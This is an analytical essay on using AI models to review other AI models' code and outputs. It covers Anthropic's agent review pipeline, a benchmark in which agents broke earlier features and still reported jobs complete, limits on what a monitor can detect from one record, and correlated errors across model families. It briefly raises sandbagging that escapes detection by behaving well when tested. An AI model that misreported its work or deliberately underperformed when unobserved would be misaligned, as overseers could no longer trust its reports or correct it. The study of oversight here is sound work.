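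A classifier also rates the risk of each change and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Some parts of the code always require a person. According to paddo, these include billing and the automatic updater, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. In a July 2026 interview published by Simon Willison, the team said it still reviewed critical changes by hand but relied increasingly on automated review for the outer parts of the product.

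After approval, the tests run again on the latest version of the code. The team can hide a new feature behind a switch, give it to employees first and release it gradually. If something goes wrong, the team can turn the feature off or undo the change.

Reviews between agents can also go on for a long time. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a change that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. paddo reports that the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink. The team also turns past incidents into test cases and keeps a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if it raises the reviewer's score on those cases.

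Between June and September 2026, the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert (undo) fell by more than 40%. This is good evidence that the process as a whole handled much more code without an obvious collapse in quality. It is weaker evidence of how many faults reached users, because the total number of reverts could still have risen. If the team had merged 1,000 changes and reverted 50, doubling the changes and cutting the share by 40% would give 2,000 changes and 60 reverts.

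A revert also requires someone to notice the fault and choose to undo the change. The team sometimes writes a further fix or turns a feature off instead, and a security hole may go unnoticed for months. The share could also fall because Claude wrote better code, people split their work into smaller changes, or the tests improved. Even if review caused the whole drop, the figure can't show whether a reviewer from another developer would have done better, because the team didn't report trying one.

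Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer. When it launched its review product in March 2026, it said the share of its own code changes receiving substantive comments had risen from 16% to 54%. That measures how often the reviewer made substantive comments, not how many faults it caught. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* that the company added Claude Ship, a set of agents that review changes on GitHub, in November.

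### Faults that every Claude might miss

paddo objects that the bug hunters, the voters and the security reviewer in Anthropic's process are all Claude, so their votes aren't independent. Comfy's *How we got four rival AI labs to fight* calls agreement among related models "fake consensus". The company uses one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot. On one change to its image-editing software, two of the four each found a bug that the other three missed.

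Suppose three voters each wrongly confirm a false finding 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority will confirm it about 10% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 20%. Copies of one model probably fall in between, because their answers vary from run to run.

Another, more basic limit of voting is that the voters judge only the findings that the bug hunters raise. They can remove false alarms but can't recover a fault that every hunter missed. Only the hunters can raise the catch rate, and if they are all Claude, running more of them helps only with faults that Claude sometimes notices.

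Addy Osmani, one of Wang's two co-authors, made a similar argument four months before Anthropic published its account. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) calls four copies of one model "a single reviewer with a larger invoice" and cites an engineer who ran four commercial review tools on 146 real changes. The tools flagged 617 different places in the code, of which 93.4% were flagged by only one tool and none by all four.

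That result is weaker than it looks. Some of the flags were presumably false alarms, which would be unlikely to overlap, and the tools differed in their instructions and methods as well as their models. The result also needs to be compared with four runs of a single tool, which might flag many different places too, as the changing scores in Song's experiment suggest.

The objection does identify a problem that Anthropic's process can't measure well from the inside. The test cases come from past incidents, so they contain only faults that someone discovered. If every Claude model overlooks a certain kind of security hole and no attacker or user has exposed it, it won't appear in the test cases, and a reviewer can get a perfect score while missing it. Tests, people and failures in use might reveal the hole, but another round of Claude reviews probably won't.

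Anthropic could estimate this gap by having a fresh Claude session and an equally capable model from another developer each review the same sample of approved changes. This would provide the comparison that paddo's log lacks, but it would not reveal faults that both models miss.

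## The case that the check must come from outside the models

Reviewing models can all miss a fault, however capable or independent they are, if the material they can read lacks the fact that would expose it. On this view, the deciding check has to come from something that can supply that fact, such as a test, a second run, a proof checker or a user.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, a November study from Amazon (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), describes one such fault. GPT-5.6 was adding features to cleo, a Python library for command-line programs. The first request was for three labels, each of which would turn a function into a command when attached to it. GPT-5.6 did this correctly. The next request was to let programmers attach all three labels to the same function. Working in a new conversation, GPT-5.6 concluded there was no earlier behaviour to preserve and rewrote two of the labels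 so that they no longer created a command on their own. The new feature worked, and GPT-5.6 reported the job complete. A reviewer given only the second request would have had little reason to object, but two hidden tests from the first request now failed.

### Agents that build on their own mistakes

Cuadron and Gupta built a benchmark to measure how often agents leave such mistakes behind. From the histories of 140 open-source Python projects, they assembled 280 chains of 20 requests, with each request based on a real change by the project's developers. A model wrote each request from the tests the developers had added with the change, and the agents never saw those tests. An agent handled each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it had left after the previous request, and nobody told it whether that code was right. After each request, a separate program ran the hidden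 tests for that request and all earlier ones. An agent completed a chain if its final code passed every test that still applied.

Ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and Moonshot completed 51% of chains on average, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. But the models fulfilled about 95% of single requests when they started from the developers' code, and they did almost as well on their own code if it had passed the hidden tests.

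Much of that fall is compounding, since an agent that gets each request right 95% of the time gets 20 in a row right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). But uncaught mistakes also made later work harder. For three models, the failure rate on the same requests was 9 to 19 percentage points higher when the code contained an uncaught mistake than when it was the developers' own code, although the interval for the smallest difference included zero. The agents seldom fixed failures later, and only 27% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again.

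The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests almost as often as submissions overall (8.3% compared with 8.6%). An agent that misunderstands a request is likely to test for the wrong behaviour too.

### The same models as reviewers

To test whether a second model could still catch these mistakes, the researchers took 109 wrong implementations by each of the ten models. They paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request, which the same model had produced in another attempt. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written them. A reviewer could write and run its own tests, with up to 60 model calls and 45 minutes of running time, before it accepted or rejected the code.

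| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 |
| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 0.01 |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 0.01 |
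| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | −0.02 |

Some reviews ended without a verdict. These lower J, so it can't always be worked out from the other two columns.

Seven reviewers were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models were strict, though less so with their own code, as a later section discusses. But they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code, so their strictness was not much more useful than the other reviewers' leniency. Even Claude Opus 5.5 rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one in only 19% of pairs.

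Being able to run the code didn't solve the problem. The reviewers wrote working tests in at least 94% of reviews, but the best reviewer's tests failed the wrong version and passed the correct one in only 13% of pairs, and the worst reviewer's in 2%. A reviewer still has to know what the program should do, which running it doesn't show.

In the chains, about 8.6% of requests introduced a new failure. If Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 1,000 such submissions at the rates in the table, it would flag about 20 of the 86 faulty ones and 71 of the 914 sound ones. It would miss the other 66 faulty submissions, and nearly four in five of its flags would be false.

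These figures measure only how well reviewers catch faults that survive the author's own checks. All the wrong code had already been submitted as finished, usually after testing, so most of the easy faults were gone. Rougher work gives a reviewer more to find, as GPT-5.5's reviews of its own quick drafts showed in the contest-programming study. But coding agents now routinely test their work before anyone reviews it, so the harder faults are the relevant ones for them.

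Some of the code counted as wrong may also have been acceptable. A Claude model re-ran the doubtful failures from the chains and concluded that in 795 of all 4,787 failures (17%), the hidden test was stricter than the request or conflicted with it. A reviewer could reasonably accept such code. Even if 17% of the wrong code in the review experiment was of this kind, and Claude Opus 5.5 accepted all of it, it still accepted 72% of the rest.

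The table also partly supports the view that ability matters. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5 in May, July and September 2026, and their J rose from 0.03 to 0.08 to 0.15. All three reviewed the same code, so the older models must have failed to use evidence that the newest one could use.

### One message from outside

Cuadron and Gupta next tested how much a small amount of outside information would help. Whenever an agent's code failed a hidden test, they gave the agent the same request again in a new conversation, with a message that external verification had failed. They didn't tell the agent which test had failed, and it had one chance to repair the code before the next request.

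This raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 percentage point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3, and for seven of the ten models the interval excluded zero. The repairs also increased, by 3 to 9 points, the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked, probably because an agent in a new conversation had to work out the code again before it could fix it.

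A more specific message helped more. When the researchers named the failing tests, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its failures in one round. With the bare message, it repaired 16.8% in one round and 28.8% after up to four rounds.

No real team has a checker that is always right, so the researchers also tried one that caught every failure but wrongly rejected some correct work. For this test, each agent kept a single conversation throughout the chain. GPT-6 Astra completed 49% of 100 chains without a checker and 64% with a perfect one. It still completed 64% when the checker rejected a tenth of its correct submissions, but only 53% when the checker rejected half. An agent can apparently tolerate about as many false alarms as Claude Opus 5.5 raised as a reviewer. Opus 5.5's larger problem as a checker is that it would miss most of the failures.

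### What a single record can show

A low J can mean either that the evidence was missing or that the reviewer overlooked it. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) separates the two. Its main example is an assistant that serves many customers and sometimes gives one of them another's personal data. The reply "Your delivery address is 14 Mill Lane" looks the same whether or not the address belongs to the customer who asked, so a reviewer with only the transcript can't detect the leak.

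Xu uses total variation distance (TV) to set a limit on such reviewers. For any set of possible records, a faulty run and a sound run each have some probability of producing a record in that set. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all such sets. It is 0 if faulty and sound runs produce every record equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same record.

Suppose that 30% of leaks show the customer a blood type where an address should be. The other leaks, and all sound replies, show an ordinary address, with every address equally likely. The set that best separates the two is the records with a blood type, so TV is 0.3. A reviewer that flags exactly those records catches 30% of leaks and raises no false alarms. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of sound work that it passes, is (30% + 100%) ÷ 2 = 65%. No reviewer can do better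 from the record alone, because in general

balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2.

The proof starts from the set of records that a reviewer flags. The reviewer's catch rate is the probability that a faulty run produces a record in that set, and its false-alarm rate is the probability that a sound run does. J is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, so it can't exceed TV. Balanced accuracy equals 1/2 + J/2. The limit applies to any model from any developer, and to any number of models that vote on the same record.

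Xu tested nine models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on records with a known TV. When TV was 0, they scored at chance, as any model must. When TV was 1, every leak showed the wrong kind of value for its field and a 20-line program scored 100%, but the models averaged only 60.9%. For seven of the models, Xu added a sentence to the prompt asking whether the value was the right kind for the field, and their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. These are old models, and current ones would probably use more of the evidence, but they still couldn't beat chance at TV 0.

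### What a second run adds

The overseer can get the missing fact from a second run by changing the other customers' data and sending the same request again. If the address in the reply changes, the first reply depended on data it should not have used. The table gives the models' average balanced accuracy when TV was 0 for the single record.

| What the reviewer had | Without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
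|---|---|---|
| One record | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Two records from real runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One record and the customer's true data (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

In the top right cell, the models had to imagine the second run and apply the rule to it. The value they imagined matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. The reviewer needed both the real run and an explicit instruction about what to compare.

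That instruction is hard to get right, because an assistant may word its reply differently each time. Models that compared only the requested field caught 99.7% of the leaks in that field, but only 1.4% of those in a passing remark elsewhere in the reply. Models that compared everything caught 90.4% of the leaks in passing remarks, but they also flagged 75.7% of the sound replies.

The method was also less dependable on a second problem, whether an assistant's verdict on a claim simply follows the user's opinion. The second run and the rule averaged 83.9% on this problem, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. A team would have to test the method on each kind of fault before relying on it.

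A simple outside check found a flaw in Xu's own benchmark that two leading models had missed. The models had approved all 40 test cases in an early version, agreeing that none could be judged from one record. A basic statistical test then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable cases, so a reviewer could beat chance by suspecting large values. Correcting this overturned three of Xu's findings.

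### When the evidence is already there

Many failures can be caught without outside information. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent AI systems. In 72% of them, evidence contradicting the mistake appeared in the transcript before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

They also describe a run in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. A model reading the transcript could have spotted this without outside help.

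Claude had the information that every run had failed when it did the annotation, which makes contradictions easier to find. A reviewer checking a run in progress would probably find fewer. Even so, the result is a good reason to have a model read the whole transcript, including the tool results the agents ignored, before anyone pays for a more expensive check.

### Reviewers without the source

A reviewer sometimes misses an error because it wasn't given the document that shows the error. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that looked up the cost of adding a second floor to a house and replied that its sources didn't give the cost. A judge model that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When it also saw the sources, it pointed out that one of them gave a price per square foot.

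Researchers at Hosho compared three judges on 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents. The judges' balanced accuracy was 56.5% to 58.7% without the documents and 77.5% to 79.5% with them, so the weakest judge with the documents scored 18.8 points higher than the strongest judge without them. The differences between judges were much smaller, even though Claude Opus 4.8 cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest. For this kind of work, attaching the right document is a much better use of money than upgrading the reviewer.

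The judge has to be given the right document. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge the source for a different answer, its false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. On news summaries, seeing the article improved the judge's precision, but adding a correct summary written by a person removed 82% of that gain. They think the judge was rejecting true statements because the person's summary had left them out.

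A false complaint does more harm when software acts on it automatically. In another experiment, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B revised 1,080 of their own answers to instructions with requirements that a program could check, such as length or format. Before revision, the answers met 84% of the requirements. The results afterwards depended on the feedback:

| Feedback | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Reports from a judge that saw only the answer | 70% |
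| An instruction to revise, with no report | 87% |
| Reports from a judge that also saw the instructions | 88% |
| The program's list of failed requirements | 90% |

The models fixed 90 requirements with reports from the judge that saw only the answer, and 98 with no report. But with the reports, they broke 331 requirements that they had previously met, compared with 56 without them. When the researchers repeated the process on 300 of the answers, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73% after the first round, 71% after the second and 68% after the third.

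Few real reviewers would know so little about the task. In a more realistic version, the judge saw the user's request without the detailed requirements, as might happen if a company kept those requirements in separate instructions to the assistant. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points. A plain instruction to revise the same answers raised it by about 6 points.

Telling a model to revise its work without giving it a reviewer's report can make the work worse. On arithmetic problems, this cut the share of correct solutions from 88% to 69%. Reports from Gemini 2.5 Flash left the share slightly below 88%, even when Gemini could see the problem. Telling the model which answers were wrong raised it to 91%. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the reviewer, reports based on the full material improved results on all three sets of tasks, so the reviewer's ability still matters once it has the evidence.

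The revising models were small, and larger ones might break less. But leading models also broke features in Amazon's chains, even when the message prompting the repair was correct, so they have the same problem to some extent. A team that automates revision should therefore recheck the revised work and keep the original if the new version does worse.

### Comparing the outside checks

| Check | What it can settle | Main cost | Where it isn't available |
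|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Whether the program behaves as expected in the tested cases | Writing and maintaining the tests | Behaviour that nobody thought to test |
| Second run | Whether a result changes when it shouldn't | Another run, and a copy of the system to run it on | Actions that nobody can safely repeat |
| Proof checker | Whether a program meets a formal specification in every case the proof covers | Writing the specification and the proof | Requirements that nobody can state formally |
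| Source or stored record | Whether a statement agrees with it | Finding the right material and getting access | Questions that no record answers |
| User or expert | Whether the result is what they wanted | Their time | Faults that they can't see, or more work than they can check |

Tests are the obvious first choice for checking code because they are cheap to run. Cuadron and Gupta estimate that one round of hidden tests took 16 to 17 seconds and cost about a tenth of a cent in computing. That figure leaves out writing the tests, which is most of the expense. Human reviewers are far slower, and OpenAI's contractors took around fifty minutes per example.

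If a model also writes the tests, the expected results come from its own reading of the request. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write tests from the requests alone and ran them on the developers' correct code. The correct code passed only 30% to 56% of the test sets, depending on the model. Tests are more useful to a team if they already existed, or if someone who knows what the software is for wrote or at least read them.

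A proof checker covers cases that no test would reach, but it has a similar weakness. It confirms only that the program matches the specification, so someone still has to check that the specification matches what the customer wanted.

The user is often the only one who knows that. Users can help without reading the code or finding the cause of a fault, since even being told only that something had failed helped most of the agents. Cuadron and Gupta advise people to try each feature before asking for the next one, and to describe what went wrong.

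Some questions have no good outside check. Tests and users may miss a security hole until an attacker finds it. A second run could in principle show whether a model does worse on purpose when it thinks nobody is watching, but a model that recognises the test can behave well in both runs. Nobody can try out a plan whose results will take years to appear. For such questions, teams still depend on people or models reading the work. If several models read it, it matters a great deal whether they make the same mistakes.

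## Whether separately trained models make the same mistakes

A second model helps only where its errors differ from the first model's. Software engineers faced the same question about human programmers in the 1980s, when N-version programming relied on separately written programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

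Twenty-seven students at two universities received the same specification and instructions not to discuss it with each other. Each student wrote a program that used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch a missile interceptor. A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then it ran on a million more. It failed a test if any of its 241 results differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

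Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Working at different universities didn't prevent shared faults, since all those found in the first analysis involved programs from both universities.

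Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, so people make mistakes in the same places. They also suggested that compilers and tests remove most of the individual slips and leave the misconceptions that people share. If so, the faults that remain after a coding agent tests its own work may be the ones other models are most likely to share.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The two had tested one small program and concluded only that extra versions may help less than they would if the versions failed independently, not that they are useless.

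### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the original specification to five coding tools running 23 models and had them write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the entry tests.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the experiment | 27 | 48 |
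| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |

The agents' programs failed less often, but they still often failed the same tests. The researchers took programs that had failed at least once and compared 158 pairs from different coding tools. In 87 pairs, both programs failed exactly the same tests.

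Most of the overlap came from one geometry mistake. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many agents measured the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For example, the points (0, 0), (1, 0.1) and (2, 0) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. A reviewer that makes the same mistake would find nothing wrong with the code.

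Combining programs still reduced failures. When three programs voted on each result, the average fell from 387 to 131 failures per million tests. However, more than half of the original average came from a single program that failed 10,469 times, and any two reliable programs can outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed 419 tests. None of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so choosing a Codex program would have worked better than voting.

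This is again only one program. The specification has also been public since 1986, so the models may have seen it, or discussions of its difficulties, in training.

### Measuring overlap beyond chance

Accurate models often give the same answer even if their mistakes have nothing in common, so counting how often two models agree can make them look more alike than they are. If their errors are independent, two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, compared with 25% for two models that are each right half the time.

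Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) to correct for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A model answering a multiple-choice question gives each option a probability. Multiplying two models' probabilities for each option and adding up the products gives their observed agreement on that question. The pair's overall observed agreement is the average over all questions.

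Chance agreement depends on how accurate the models are. If *a* and *b* are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer, and every question has *k* options, then

chance agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) ÷ (*k* − 1).

The first term covers questions that both models get right, and the other covers questions on which both happen to choose the same wrong option. CAPA is 0 if the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 if they always agree.

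Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, and each gets 90 right. If only their chosen answers are known, CAPA assigns each chosen answer a probability of 1. The agreement expected by chance is 0.81 + 0.01 ÷ 3, or about 0.813. Suppose both models miss five of the same questions and give the same wrong answer on four of them. They are both right on 85 questions and agree on 89, so CAPA is (0.89 − 0.813) ÷ (1 − 0.813), or about 0.41. Two models that each get 50 right would have nearly the same CAPA, 0.40, if they agreed on only 60 questions.

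Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare 130 models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. If the trend continues, a reviewing model from another developer will be less useful as models improve, while people will also find it harder to check the work themselves.

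But errors in the answer key could produce some of this trend. Suppose the key is wrong on five questions out of 100, and two models answer every question correctly. Each scores 95% and they agree on every answer, so their CAPA is 1, although neither has made a mistake. As models improve, a larger share of their apparent errors comes from the key. Badly written wrong options could have a similar effect, because a weak model may choose any of them, while a strong one chooses only the most plausible.

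### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler measure on over 350 models. It counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong.

When two models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, across pairs drawn from 71 models. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched a third of the time. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, pairs drawn from 349 models matched 42% of the time. That is further above chance than the HELM result, because most of the questions had ten options and random choices among the wrong ones would have matched only 12.7% of the time.

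The researchers then estimated the effect of each characteristic of a pair, holding the others constant. Having the same developer raised the match rate by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. Sharing a base architecture (the same underlying design) added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different developers. On HELM, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy added about 5.5 points.

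The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often they fail on the same questions. Two models could fail independently and still choose the same wrong option whenever both failed. Both rates matter for a reviewer that solves the problem itself and compares answers. For a reviewer that looks for faults in code, the important question is whether it misses the faults that the model that wrote the code missed.

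Shared errors also limit the accuracy of a vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong option and could outvote those that were right.

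Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions such a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that two models err on exactly the same items. A standard formula for correlated samples gives

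9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%.

### From multiple choice to code

Multiple-choice results may not carry over to code review. A four-option question has only three wrong answers, while a program can be wrong in far more ways. Models also develop habits that matter only in multiple-choice tests. Ali (2026) found in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* that the largest shared pattern in 24 models' errors, apart from overall skill, was a preference for particular answer letters. The pattern depended on one small model, but it shows how the format can link models' errors for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

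Multiple-choice questions can also hide shared failures, because when dozens of models guess among four options, at least one is almost certain to be right by luck. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers and counted the questions that every model got wrong. Almost no graduate-level science questions fell into this group when they were multiple-choice, but 12.7% of the same questions did when the models had to write their own answers.

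All the models failed on the same 7.9% of the programming problems that Chen graded by running the code. No vote or other way of choosing among their programs could have solved those problems, but a reviewer might still have noticed that the programs were wrong.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem. In 66% of pairs, the programs failed the same tests significantly more often than chance predicts. This rose to 72% on unusual inputs, such as the largest ones a problem allowed.

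When five programs from the same model voted, they achieved 24% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Using programs from more than one model raised this to 44%, while changing the prompt made almost no difference. Even the most reliable pair of models, at 97%, did slightly worse than its stronger member alone, at 98%.

The stronger models' failures were more distinct from those of other models, contrary to the trend that Goel and colleagues found. The researchers suggest that strong models avoid the simple errors that weaker ones share. On one problem, for example, 254 programs were too slow on large inputs, and 209 of them came from four models. The study didn't include the most capable models of its time, so it doesn't show whether their failures are becoming more or less alike.

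Failures that look different can also have the same cause. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most took the same shortcut of using a grid's overall dimensions when the answer depended on its layout. Counting failed tests can therefore make models look more independent than they are.

All of this evidence concerns models as authors. The evidence on models as reviewers is more limited, although in Song's experiment Claude and GPT-5.4 also found more errors in common than would be expected if they found errors independently.

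### What a different family changes

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studies how often two models accept the same false claim, which it calls false agreement. People miss these errors if they investigate only when the models disagree.

Suppose one reviewer wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 20%. If their errors are independent, 2% of false claims get past both (0.1 × 0.2). At worst, the second reviewer accepts every false claim that the first accepts, and 10% get past both. At best, no false claim gets past both. Two reviewers' individual error rates therefore leave a wide range of possible error rates for the pair.

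The error correlation determines where in this range a pair falls. If the reviewers' error rates are *p* and *q* and the correlation between their errors is *r*, the share of false claims that both accept is

*pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*)).

In the example, this comes to 2% + 12% × *r*. Reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers false agreement from 6.3% to 5.1%. Halving the weaker reviewer's error rate to 10% lowers it to 4.2%, even with the correlation still at 0.36. So making a reviewer more accurate can reduce false agreement more than making it more independent.

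These calculations require someone to know which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without that knowledge. They paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about the false one, so two models that each accept both must share an error.

The test gives only a minimum for the shared error rate, because models can also share an error without contradicting themselves. If both say that 61 is larger and deny that it is smaller, their answers are consistent and wrong. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true claim. The test shows a shared error rate of at least 6%, but the real rate is 10%. Without further assumptions, no analysis of the answers alone can identify the other four shared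 errors.

The researchers tested 15 open-weight models from five families (Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J) on five sets of claims, ranging from short facts to statements about film reviews. They measured each model's verdict by the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether a claim was true. They also measured it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones using the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads.

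The models answered "Yes" too readily, so the researchers raised the threshold for a "Yes" until each model accepted as many claims as its probe did. With that correction, two models both accepted the same false claim in 13.3% of cases on average, compared with 9.1% for one type of probe. The probes did better because they were more accurate, though their errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers. The test with opposites detected 30% to 78% of the errors that the corrected answers shared, depending on the set of claims.

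The comparison between families used mass-mean probes, which rely on the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and logistic probes, which are standard fitted classifiers.

| Probe | Models compared | Error correlation | False claims both accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
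| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Using different families reliably reduced the correlation but hardly changed how often both models were wrong, partly because two of the families contained only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average. Even without them, using different families lowered false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of probe and left it at 8.4% with the other. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% among individual pairs, so a team would learn far more by testing a particular pair than by checking who trained each model.

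A second model still helped somewhat, disagreeing on average with about 40% of the more accurate model's errors, which would have flagged them. The researchers also trained a classifier to find the errors that both models shared. Of the claims it ranked most suspicious, 31% to 48% were shared errors, compared with 5% to 18% of randomly chosen claims. The classifier did just as well with one model's activations as with both, but much worse on kinds of claims it hadn't been trained on.

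The result on families comes from probes, so it may not hold for the verdicts that models write. The researchers trained both probes in a pair on the same labelled claims, which may have made their errors more alike, although training them on separate claims left false agreement unchanged. The models also couldn't reason before answering, and they judged fixed claims instead of another model's code.

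Chen's figures, which come from models' ordinary answers, also suggest that belonging to the same family has a small effect. In a pool of 15 models, the average error correlation on a mixture of tests was 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them. On a harder set of questions, it was 0.40 within families and 0.38 across them.

### Why models share mistakes

Models from different developers learn from much of the same public text, including its errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites several studies in which models reproduced false statements from their training data, and notes that later training removes some common misconceptions. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that the bugs models write often resemble common human ones, because models learn from human code that contains mistakes. Shared training data is therefore a plausible cause of shared mistakes,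 but this evidence doesn't show that two particular models picked up the same error from the same source. To show that, researchers would need to train models on collections of text whose overlap they controlled.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also suggests that shared data may explain similar errors in forecasting. On 568 questions about future events, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. But forecast errors can be highly correlated even without a shared mistake. If two forecasters give every event a 50% chance, their errors will be identical, even if nobody could have predicted the events better.

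Models may also learn mistakes from each other. A model trained on the answers of another company's model can pick up errors that its own developer's data never contained. In the most suggestive case, Kim and colleagues found that when a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. One may derive from the other, or both from a common source, but a single unexplained pair is little evidence of how common this is.

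Similar training methods may also help explain why models make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models that had been through instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. But developers often use similar examples for instruction tuning, so this result doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the data. Goel and colleagues' results also suggest that using Mamba, a design quite different from that of most language models, may not be enough to make errors more varied.

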